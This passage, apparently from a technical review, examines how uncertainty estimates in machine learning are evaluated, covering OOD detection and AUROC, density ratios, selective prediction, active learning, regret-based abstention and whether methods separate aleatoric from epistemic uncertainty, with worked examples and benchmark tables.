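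Temperature scaling can't represent epistemic uncertainty, because it only divides a single network's raw outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. Yet its AUROC on near-OOD images for ImageNet was slightly higher than the deep ensemble's, so a method evidently doesn't need a second-order distribution to achieve a respectable AUROC.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared mutual information with epistemic measures derived from the Brier score and from the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right. With three training methods on CIFAR-10 and three OOD test sets, mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations. It led the Brier version by only 0.004 to 0.013 and the zero-one version by 0.037 to 0.134. The zero-one measure is zero whenever all the candidate predictions agree on the top class,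 even if one gives it a probability of 0.99 and another 0.51. However, the credal wrapper's measure beat mutual information on the same networks in the later benchmark, and Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier warn that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

### What the best detector ranks by

Let p_id(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs and p_ood(x) that of OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible detector ranks inputs by

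r(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. Flagging a small region catches some share of the OOD inputs and falsely flags some share of the in-distribution ones, and the ratio is the first share divided by the second. Flagging the regions with the highest ratio first therefore catches the most OOD inputs at any false-alarm rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

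This ratio includes neither the labels nor the prediction task, so the best detector is the same for a model trained to name the species in a photograph and a model trained on the same photographs to tell day from night. But the two models could need very different amounts of data before their confidence was justified.

A one-dimensional example shows how much detecting OOD inputs can differ from predicting well. Suppose training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The ratio of the OOD density to the training density is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector ranks inputs by x. Now take two predictors, each given the correct form of its function and the noise variance of 1. One learns the slope of a line through the origin from n training points, and its epistemic variance is about x²/n. The other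 learns a constant from n training points, and its epistemic variance is 1/n everywhere.

| Score | x = −3 | x = 0 | x = 2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector, r(x) | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| Unknown slope, 100 points | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Unknown slope, 10,000 points | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.86 |
| Unknown constant, 100 points | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Training inputs are 90 times rarer at x = −3 than at 0, and the slope learner is rightly less certain there than at the other two inputs. The best detector ranks x = −3 as the least likely of the three to be OOD, because OOD inputs almost never occur there. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the detector's ranking would reverse, but the predictors should stay the same.

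The AUROC also does not depend on the size of the uncertainty. The slope learner's variance falls a hundredfold between 100 and 10,000 points, but its AUROC does not change. The constant learner has exactly the right epistemic uncertainty, yet its AUROC is no better than chance.

Paplhám and colleagues built a richer example, with one region where the function oscillates quickly, one where training inputs are rare and one where the noise is large. For each task, they used the optimal score to select 20% of the inputs. The OOD detector selected inputs in the region where training inputs are rare, whereas ranking by regret selected inputs where the predictor was wrong.

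The test can even lower a model's score for tracking scarcity within the training distribution. Suppose a tenth of the in-distribution test inputs are of a kind that was rare in training, and a model is rightly as uncertain about them as about the OOD inputs. If it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC is 0.95, but it would be 1 if the model were falsely confident about the rare inputs.

Finally, the AUROC averages over thresholds, but a user has to choose one. Many benchmarks therefore also report how many OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 accepts about two-thirds of OOD inputs at that threshold, which is too many for anyone relying on it to stop unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection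 performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) ask whether the usual metrics fit practical needs.

### Which unfamiliar inputs

The best detector depends on p_ood, so the outcome of the test does too. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports an extreme case for models trained on images from a single domain. At the 95% threshold, one detector accepted 1.09% of OOD images from other domains but 81.21% of those from the same domain. Testing it only on images from other domains would have made the problem look solved.

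Current detectors still perform poorly on hard near-OOD images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) drew its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set and tried 21 detectors on each of eight image classifiers. At the 95% threshold, every combination of detector and classifier accepted most of the OOD images. The paper also tested eight models that match images with text. For six of them, adding a vocabulary of words for unfamiliar things worked better than the best score computed from their ordinary outputs, and performance depended heavily on the choice of words. One would expect both the improvement and the sensitivity to word choice if detection requires information about p_ood.

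Researchers also disagree about what should count as OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe the task as notoriously ill-defined. Some tests use new classes, while others change the style or quality of images but keep the correct label. When only the style changes, a model trained on photographs may still recognize cartoon cats reliably. If so, it should be confident about them, but that confidence will give it a low AUROC. When the class is new, as when a cow-or-camel classifier is shown a screwdriver, there is no correct split of probability between cow and camel. The model's regret is therefore undefined, and we can't use the test to determine how uncertain the model should have been.

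Mistakes in building the test sets can also distort the results. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The benchmark labeled memos as OOD, but both the network's training data and the detector's reference data included memos, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, which is hard to separate for other reasons, so this error is probably uncommon in the standard benchmarks. Balachandran also cites a 2023 finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that more than half of the images in some popular OOD sets for ImageNet showed objects from the training classes. They created NINCO as a clean replacement.

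OOD detection also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. Average OOD detection at first improved with accuracy on ordinary images, then got worse among the most accurate models. Results for individual detectors varied even more, so a high AUROC applies to a particular combination of detector, training method and OOD set.

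### The argument that detectors address the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better test sets and scores will not solve the problem. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features on which they differ. If an airplane happens to resemble a dog on those features, the classifier will confidently label it a dog. Uncertainty-based detectors measure doubt about which known label to give, and feature-based detectors measure how unusual the network's internal representation of the input is, but neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

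To show how features can fail, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. The network classified the three training classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. They also trained a linear classifier directly on the features of ImageNet images and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, to see how well any detector could do with those features. The classifier's AUROC on Yang and colleagues' new-class images stayed below 0.95, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a detector with a curved boundary could in principle beat a linear one.

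Doubt about labels is an unreliable sign that an input is OOD, because a model can be unsure about in-distribution inputs and confident about OOD ones. Many in-distribution ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model is rightly unsure which label to give. Detectors separated these photographs from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, detectors based on the classifier's outputs accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the 95% threshold. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. This last result is weaker evidence because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model's confidence may have been justified.

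Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be what identifies OOD inputs. With unlimited in-distribution data, they reason, the posterior concentrates on one set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist and the density ratio is unchanged. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed network features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network without a posterior.

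Whether epistemic uncertainty must vanish depends on the model. It does when the training data can determine every parameter, as in the slope example, and once the slope is learned, low uncertainty at distant inputs is justified. But a flexible model can remain epistemically uncertain far from the data, as the earlier example with a bump-shaped feature did. Even if epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero everywhere, it may still rank inputs in the same order and so give the same AUROC, as it did in the slope example. The decline that Li and colleagues found is easier to explain if the detector used total uncertainty, because the shrinking epistemic part soon becomes small relative to ordinary uncertainty about labels.

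One remedy is to show the model some OOD examples during training. A classifier trained to distinguish equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs should ideally output p_id/(p_id + p_ood), which ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that many methods that use OOD training data estimate combinations of the same core quantities. But the training examples have to resemble the OOD inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "OOD" class. It then recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers. Detection improved on most new-class test sets, but accuracy on images with label-preserving changes fell by more than 10%.

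Later work has mostly built on this critique. Paplhám and colleagues cite it when they separate the density ratio from regret, and Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier cite it as a reason for caution about their own results. Balachandran describes the leaked-memo problem as complementary to the critique, because a corrected protocol can remove that problem. Even after the correction, a classifier with access to OOD labels separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

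This critique weakens the inference from a high AUROC in OOD detection to good epistemic uncertainty. It also means that a low AUROC may reflect a mismatch between the tasks rather than a fault in the uncertainty. A low AUROC can still be a useful warning. On CIFAR-10, for example, an ensemble whose members shared everything but their last layer had an AUROC of 0.50 in Hofman, Damke and colleagues' benchmark, while separately trained networks reached 0.90 or more. That gap is good reason to check whether the ensemble's members disagree where they should.

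### Measuring sparsity directly

Since the aim is to find out where data is scarce, it may seem simpler to measure that and leave the model's uncertainty out of it. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe two common ways to do so with a network's features. Nearest-neighbour scores take the average distance from the new input to the k closest inputs in a reference set. Mahalanobis scores fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and measure the distance to the closest class mean:

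d(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of features at x, μ_c is the mean for class c and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. Dividing by the covariance gives a difference less weight in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot. Scores of this kind were the best detectors for six of the eight image classifiers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, although they still missed most of the OOD images.

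A Mahalanobis score captures only part of data scarcity, because it reflects an input's distance from the training data but not the amount of that data. As the training set grows, the estimated means and covariance stabilize, so an input three standard deviations out gets about the same score after a thousand examples as after a million. The posterior network in the benchmark table was designed to include the amount of data. For each class, it multiplies the estimated density at the input by the number of training examples in that class, which gives a rough count of similar examples. At a density of 0.01, that count is 1 for a class with 100 examples and 100 for a class with 10,000. This count measures scarcity almost directly, but it depends on an accurate density estimate, and the method had the lowest AUROC on ImageNet of any in the table.

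Feature-based scores also can't detect differences that the network's features don't capture. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that classifiers tend to discard information that doesn't help with classification, even if it might have revealed an unfamiliar input. Many of the remaining features can be irrelevant to distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a given OOD set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis scores rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those combinations made detection worse on other OOD sets, and in-distribution data alone would not have been enough to choose them.

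Estimating the density of the raw inputs avoids the classifier, but low density is the best possible score only if p_ood is constant, meaning that the OOD inputs are spread evenly. Whether they are spread evenly depends on how the inputs are described. For example, suppose training squares have sides spread evenly between 1 and 3, so that every side length in that range has a density of 0.5. If the same squares are described by area, the density falls from 0.25 for the smallest to 0.083 for the largest, so large squares look more unusual than small ones. The ratio p_ood/p_id is the same under either description, because changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor.

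A model that fits the density better can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. In the one-dimensional example, a Gaussian centred correctly on 0 has an expected held-out log-likelihood of −1.42 per input, and ranking by low density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A Gaussian wrongly centred on −2 has a log-likelihood of −3.42 but an AUROC of 0.92, because it ranks inputs almost exactly by x. Li and colleagues make this point in the same setting, then show the same effect with ImageNet features. As they moved a Gaussian model's covariance away from the one that fitted the data, its likelihood got worse and its OOD detection steadily improved. Choosing by held-out log-likelihood would again have picked the worse model, this time using the likelihood of inputs instead of outcomes.

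The best-known failures involve deep generative models, which learn a density over whole images. Li and colleagues cite 2018 papers by Hendrycks, Choi, Nalisnick and their colleagues, which found that such models could give higher likelihoods to images from outside the training distribution than to images like those in training. This is plausible because a point of high density in a space with many dimensions can be very untypical. For example, a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each followed an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the image with every number at zero would have the highest density, with a log-density 1,536 above that of a typical image, but a sample from the distribution would almost never look like it.

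Researchers proposed several fixes in 2019. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high or low, Serrà and colleagues corrected the likelihood for the complexity of the image, and Ren and colleagues compared the likelihoods from two models. In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues traced some of the failures to the architecture of one type of generative model. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022), argue that likelihood ratios are the principled approach and more than a patch for bad density estimates. On this view, choosing the second model means guessing what out-of-distribution inputs look like. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, could also fail badly at detection.

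Even a perfect measure of sparsity would show only where data is scarce, not how uncertain a model should be there. At x = 3, the slope learner and the constant learner have equally little nearby data, but the slope learner should have nine times the epistemic variance. An evaluator can therefore use a distance score to find test inputs in sparse regions, but still needs outcomes there to check the size of the model's uncertainty.

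## Choosing when to abstain, what to label and where the model errs

People usually want an uncertainty estimate to help them make a decision, such as whether to rely on a prediction or which data to collect next. Three tests judge an estimate by how well it does this. In selective prediction, the model abstains on the inputs it is most uncertain about. In active learning, it requests labels for them. In the regret task, the estimate must identify the inputs where the model falls furthest short of the best possible prediction. Each test has a different ideal score, and none of those scores simply measures how scarce the training data is.

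### Abstaining on uncertain inputs

In selective prediction, the model answers only the test inputs with the lowest uncertainty. Coverage here is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on them. The usual metric is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

Suppose the expected losses on four inputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. If the model answers them in that order, its average loss is 0.10 at 25% coverage, 0.20 at 50%, 0.33 at 75% and 0.50 at full coverage, so the area is 0.28. Swapping the last two inputs raises the area to 0.32, and a random order averages 0.50. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area so that the best order scores 0 and a random order scores 1. The swapped order then scores 0.15. Without rescaling, a more accurate model would tend to have a smaller area even if its uncertainty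 estimates were no better.

The best score for this test is the expected loss at each input:

T(x) = A(x) + E(x)

A(x) is the expected loss of the best possible prediction, and E(x) is the model's regret. By this standard, a model should abstain on a fair coin toss, however many tosses it has seen. Selective prediction therefore tests total uncertainty, and a method can do well without representing epistemic uncertainty. When Hofman, Damke and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, a single ordinary network was highly competitive and outperformed both evidential methods.

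Which inputs a model should abstain on first also depends on the loss. Suppose a model gives four classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 at one input, and 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 at another. If only the top class matters, it should abstain on the first input, where its predicted chance of error is 50% rather than 45%. Under log loss, it should abstain on the second, where the entropy is 1.18 rather than 0.69. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier therefore recommend measuring uncertainty with the same loss the evaluator will use.

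### Requesting labels where they help

Active learning starts from a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. Each round adds labels for the inputs with the highest scores and retrains the model. In classification, the usual metric is test accuracy averaged over the rounds.

If the learner can request only one label, the best choice is the input with the largest expected error reduction. Let R(D) be the expected loss, over all test inputs, of the model trained on data D. The score of input x is

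R(D) − average over y of R(D with (x, y) added)

where y follows the true distribution of labels at x. The noise in the test outcomes is the same before and after, so this is the expected fall in the model's average regret.

The gap from the earlier example shows how this differs from regret at one input. In the gap, the noise variance is 1 and the true mean has a posterior variance of 4. Suppose 0.1% of test inputs lie in the gap and the rest lie in a well-covered region with its own unknown mean, whose posterior variance is 0.1. One label in the gap lowers the variance there from 4 to 0.8 but improves the average squared error by only 0.0032. One label in the well-covered region lowers the variance there from 0.1 to 0.091, which improves the average by about 0.0091. The learner should therefore label an input in the well-covered region, although its expected regret in the gap is 40 times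 as large.

If the aim is instead to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters from one label, mutual information is the best score. Here it is 0.80 in the gap and 0.05 elsewhere, so the chosen input would be in the gap. Neither score is generally best for choosing a whole batch, because the highest-scoring inputs may be so similar that labelling one of them would have been enough.

Success in active learning is also weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, mutual information was better than the entropy of the prediction for choosing which inputs to label, even though it was usually the worse estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce that entropy. They suggest that mutual information works because it tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

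Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found that the epistemic measure based on the zero-one loss was consistently the best for choosing what to label, although it had done worst of the three measures in their OOD tests. Its advantage may depend on the setup. In Paplhám and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, it gave a deep ensemble an average accuracy of 0.834, against 0.831 for mutual information. With DropConnect, which randomly switches off weights, mutual information did better, at 0.777 against 0.761.

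Paplhám and colleagues also compared 31 ways of choosing labels for the same type of network. Under log loss, the ranking by accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking by low average regret, but only 0.17 with how well an epistemic estimate identified high-regret inputs. Active learning mostly rewards labels that produce a good predictor, regardless of how good the predictor's uncertainty estimates are.

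### Finding the inputs with high regret

A model that abstains usually passes the input to someone else, which helps little if nobody could predict the outcome better. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) therefore proposes that a model abstain when its expected regret is above a fixed threshold. The corresponding test replaces the average loss in the risk–coverage curve with the average regret. The best possible score is the true regret E(x), which the evaluator can calculate only if they know the true distribution of outcomes.

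Regret, too, depends on the loss. If an image is a cat with probability 0.9 and the model gives cat a probability of 0.55, its regret is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. Under zero-one loss it is zero, because the model still picks the more probable class. For this image, a better model would therefore help only someone who needs the probability and not just the class.

Even a model with exactly the right uncertainty cannot reach the ideal score of 0 on this test. Suppose the true mean has a posterior variance of 1 at half the inputs and 4 at the other half, and the model's errors are independent across inputs. The exact posterior variance distinguishes the two halves but not the large errors from the small ones within each half. Under squared error, it gives a normalized area of about 0.49. A score of 0 would require knowing every error in advance, so a middling score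 does not by itself show that an uncertainty estimate is poor.

### The best rule for abstaining

A user may want to limit both the average loss and the average regret on the inputs the model answers, while answering as many as possible. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is then to answer when

(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between ½ and 1. The proof assumes that the average loss and regret are finite and that exact ties in this weighted sum have probability zero.

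Answering an input adds A(x) + E(x) toward the loss limit and E(x) toward the regret limit. If we give loss and regret each a weight and add them, A(x) is multiplied by the loss weight and E(x) by the sum of both weights. Regret therefore always counts at least as much as noise. If only the loss limit matters, they count equally and the rule is ordinary selective prediction. If only the regret limit matters, λ is 1 and the rule ignores noise.

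Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images. People split evenly between cat and dog on the first, and the model predicts the same split, so under log loss A is 0.69 and E is 0. Everyone agrees that the second is a cat, but the model gives cat a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.60. Selective prediction rejects the first image before the second, while the regret task rejects the second before the first. The order changes when λ passes 0.54, so putting slightly more weight on regret is enough to reverse it.

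The theorem uses the true values of A and E, which no model has. It shows that separate estimates of noise and regret could be useful, because a user could combine them to suit either budget. It does not show that any method's estimates are good enough for this.

### How the tasks ranked fourteen methods

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on images with several human labels each, to find out whether the tests agree in practice. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image. They added eight datasets on subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species, and tested a fifteenth method on those eight. They also included APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several people's guesses of each person's age. They used the share of people who chose each label as a proxy for the true distribution.

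The table shows how closely the ranking of methods on the regret task matched their ranking on the other tests. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column compares two training runs on the regret task. For the eight datasets, the table gives the median over five, because the regret rankings on the other three were not stable enough.

| Dataset | OOD detection, near | OOD detection, far | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret task, second run |
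|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Eight image datasets (median) | – | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A method's success at OOD detection or active learning was thus a poor guide to whether it could find its own regret. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.65, so the tests could still be moderately related.

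The disagreement is clearer at the level of individual methods. This table gives the ranks of eight of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, and the last two columns use log loss.

| Method | Near OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
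| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Posterior network | 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Natural posterior network | 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

On the eight other image datasets, DDU had the best average AUROC for OOD detection (0.92) but ranked fourteenth of fifteen on the regret task. Its normalized area on that task was 0.95, hardly better than a random order.

Ranking first on the regret task does not make the evidential network the best model, because its regret was so large that its area before normalization was the worst of the fourteen methods, at 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG. The ranking also does not show that the network separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because its aleatoric estimate ordered the regret just as well. For thirteen of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate identified regret slightly or much better than the epistemic estimate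 did.

This is possible because noise and regret were high on mostly the same images, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between their true values across the test images. The networks had trained on one label per image, which may have made them overconfident on images that people find ambiguous. If so, much of their regret came from the single labels rather than from a lack of similar images.

Results on the other image datasets support this explanation. Training on the full distribution of human labels reduced regret's median share of the expected loss from 59% to 37%. On one set of tree photographs, it also reduced the correlation between the regret and selective-prediction rankings from 0.98 to 0.25. The near-perfect agreement between these two tests on CIFAR-10H is therefore a feature of that dataset and its models, and it makes the two kinds of uncertainty hard to tell apart.

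### Choosing labels by true regret

Several of these datasets have repeated labels for the training images too, so Paplhám and colleagues could choose new training labels by the model's true regret. On seven image datasets, this did worse than choosing by standard scores from the same network in 79 of 81 comparisons. With one label per image, it was worse than choosing at random in every run on six of the seven. This suggests that active learning does not test whether an estimate identifies regret, since true regret should then have been hard to beat.

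Most of that shortfall came in the early rounds. By the final round, on five of the seven datasets, the networks that had used true regret to choose what to label were more accurate than those that had chosen at random. An input can have high regret because it is unusual, and a learner with few labels may gain more from typical examples.

The age-estimation results were more favourable. When the models learned from the full distributions, choosing by true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them, one of the method's own uncertainty scores did even better. When the models learned from one label per face, choosing by true regret beat the method's epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen.

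### What the measured regret includes

Human labels are an imperfect stand-in for the truth. If 90% of fifty labels agree, that share has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. People can also agree on the wrong label, or disagree about a blurred image that has only one correct label.

Paplhám and colleagues measure regret against the best prediction that any model could make, so it includes errors due to the model's form and training as well as to too little data. To see how much the amount of data mattered, they trained networks on random samples of CIFAR-10. The average regret under log loss fell from 2.19 with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images with a different procedure still had a regret of 0.34. A lack of data accounted for much of the regret with the smallest samples, but the experiment does not separate the causes of the rest.

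Uncertainty estimates may be least useful when data is scarcest. In the same networks, the normalized area for Monte Carlo dropout was 0.75 with 2,000 labels and 0.45 with 10,000, so its estimates were much worse at finding the high-regret images when the network was trained on fewer examples.

### Whether methods separate the two uncertainties

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had earlier tested nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them produce second-order distributions, which the usual entropy formula splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi et al. concluded that the two estimates measured practically the same thing.

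They acknowledged that some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also less common in ImageNet's training data. To estimate how much, they correlated human disagreement about each image with the models' epistemic estimates and got values of at most 0.45. They also found that an ordinary network's uncertainty and a Mahalanobis score had a correlation of only 0.15. The first was related to human disagreement, and the second was the best at detecting corrupted images. However, they had fitted the Mahalanobis score using corruptions of the same kind and strength as the ones it was tested on, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were stronger.

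Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation between the estimates may be accurate, because the true quantities can be highly correlated themselves, as they are on CIFAR-10H (0.87). A high correlation therefore does not by itself prove that a method has failed. The CIFAR-10H value does not directly contradict the limit of 0.45, which came from a different dataset and used the models' own estimates in place of true regret.

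They propose a more direct check, the Pareto gap, which measures how close a method can get to the best trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret using any weighted sum of its two estimates. A gap of 0 is optimal, and a gap of 1 is no better than a random order. On two datasets where the true loss and regret clearly differed, combining the two estimates reduced the gap by a median of only 4% and 9% compared with the better single estimate, leaving median gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. So Mucsányi and colleagues inferred too much from correlation alone, but their practical conclusion holds on the few datasets where it can be tested.

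### Comparing uncertainty with single errors

Most datasets have no repeated labels, so researchers often calculate the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of its error at each test input. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) examined this measure on chemical data in *Uncertain of uncertainties?* and found it hard to interpret, because a model can be rightly unsure and still happen to make a small error. An exact Bayesian cannot score 0 on the regret task for the same reason.

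They simulated errors from normal distributions whose standard deviations equalled the stated uncertainties. The correlation was only about 0.55 over a wide range of uncertainties. It fell to 0.31 when the largest uncertainty was three times the smallest, a range they considered more realistic for chemical data. A test set with a wider mix of easy and hard molecules can therefore give a higher correlation even if the model is no better.

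This makes values hard to compare across studies. Rasmussen and colleagues describe one group that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of useful uncertainty estimates, and another that took 0.52 as a reason not to rely on the ranking. They propose simulating errors from the model's own stated uncertainties and comparing the resulting correlation with the observed one. For a model of how easily metal compounds lose an electron, the observed correlation was 0.41 and the simulated one was 0.56. The observed correlation was higher than any on their other dataset, but the model's larger uncertainty estimates were far too high.

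Rank correlation also ignores the size of the uncertainties. To check size, Rasmussen and colleagues prefer to group test inputs by predicted uncertainty and compare each group's typical error with the prediction. They tried this with random forests that predicted logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between oil and water. The forests trained on the least data, only 100 or 500 molecules, were overconfident, with larger errors than they predicted. With more data, calibration looked good on average, but low uncertainties were too low and high ones were too high.

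*Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* (2023) also found that results for molecules depend on the measure. It compared methods on four measures, including rank correlation with error, and no method did well on all of them. One had well-calibrated uncertainty by one measure but did poorly on unfamiliar molecules, where methods based on the density of the training data did relatively well.

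### Is scarcity the right target?

Paplhám and colleagues' one-dimensional example helps show when a model should be uncertain in a sparse region. They fitted an exact Bayesian regression to 50 training points, with the true function among its possible functions. Around x = 0.4, they cut the density of training points to 2% of its normal level. The ideal scores for the different tasks selected largely different inputs. Selective prediction and the regret task shared 26% of the inputs selected for either, and no other pair of tasks shared more than 35%.

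The OOD detector selected the sparse region, but predictions there can still be good. The true function changes slowly around x = 0.4, so a model can fill in the missing part from the points on either side. Conversely, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve using 500 training points, and it still made large errors that more data would not have removed.

However, the example is still consistent with a link between regret and scarcity. Outside the thinned region, the density of training points is proportional to x, so on average only about two of the 50 points fall below x = 0.2. The function goes through nearly six full cycles there and less than one over the rest of the range. Two points may be enough for a slowly changing function but are far too few for this one. If data scarcity means having too few examples to determine the prediction, it therefore depends on the function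 as well as on the number of nearby points.

True regret depends partly on luck, as with models A and B, so a better target is the expected regret over all the functions that the data leave plausible. An evaluator can check this expected regret only by averaging true regret over many largely independent errors.

### Uncertainty for a decision, or in general

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should begin with the decision. Let a be an action, z the unknown outcome and ℓ(a, z) the loss. The model's uncertainty is then the expected loss of its best action, according to its own beliefs:

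uncertainty = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

If someone must predict a single number and the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance. If they must predict a whole distribution under log loss, the uncertainty is the entropy. Two people with the same beliefs may therefore need different measures of uncertainty if they face different decisions. How much of that uncertainty more data would remove depends on which data they would collect and how the model would learn from it.

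This view explains much of the disagreement between the tests, since an estimate can be good for choosing what to label and poor for deciding when to abstain. The view also separates the model's beliefs from the evidence about whether they are right. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds by including that evidence in the definition of risk, as a bias term alongside the uncertainty terms.

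There is still a good case for a task-independent notion of epistemic uncertainty. Developers often train a model before anyone knows how people will use it, and one model may serve many users with different losses. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the right loss can be hard to know, and mention general-purpose losses as one way around the problem. Hofman, Damke and colleagues describe the intuition that epistemic uncertainty should reflect what the learner doesn't know, whatever anyone plans to do with the prediction.

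The two positions conflict less if the general notion is the model's whole set of beliefs rather than a single number. A posterior over functions, or the joint predictions it implies, does not depend on the loss. Wen and colleagues' bound implies that accurate joint predictions can serve many decisions, and each user can derive the number that suits theirs. A hospital deciding which scans to send to a specialist would calculate the expected regret on each scan, while one deciding which scans to have labelled would calculate how much each label should improve the model across all its patients.
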